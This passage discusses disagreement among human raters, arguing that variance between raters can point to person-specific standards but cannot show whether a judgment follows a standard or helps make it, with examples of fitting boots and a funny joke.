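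Chew and colleagues recognise that raters might also form such groups because they use the same mental shortcut, because they trained on the same examples, or because some are experts and others are novices. They therefore regard high variance between pairs as evidence for individual truths, but not proof. In the example of the four comments, Kofi may have his own standard of rudeness, but he may also have misunderstood the instructions or be the only one of the three who knows the slang.

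Even if we could establish that each rater has her own truth, we would not know whether her judgment makes it true or follows it. Suppose several people try on the same pair of walking boots and say whether they fit. Their answers will differ, and each person will probably give the same answer next week. There really is a separate truth for each of them, but it depends on the size of her feet and not on her opinion. The number of standards and the order of determination can therefore vary independently:

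| | Judgments follow the standard | People's responses help make the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **One standard for everyone** | Whether a tile is square | How to spell "accommodate" |
| **One standard for each person** | Whether a pair of boots fits her | Whether a joke is funny to her |

Variance helps us choose between the rows if we can rule out shared mistakes and shared training, but it doesn't help us choose between the columns. Similarly, relationalists and physicalists about colour can accept all the same measurements of where people see pure green. To distinguish the judgement about the boots from the one about the joke, we need to know what could show that the person was wrong. Someone who was sure in the shop that her boots fitted may find out that they don't when she has blisters after ten miles. It is hard to think of a similar discovery about a joke that made her laugh.
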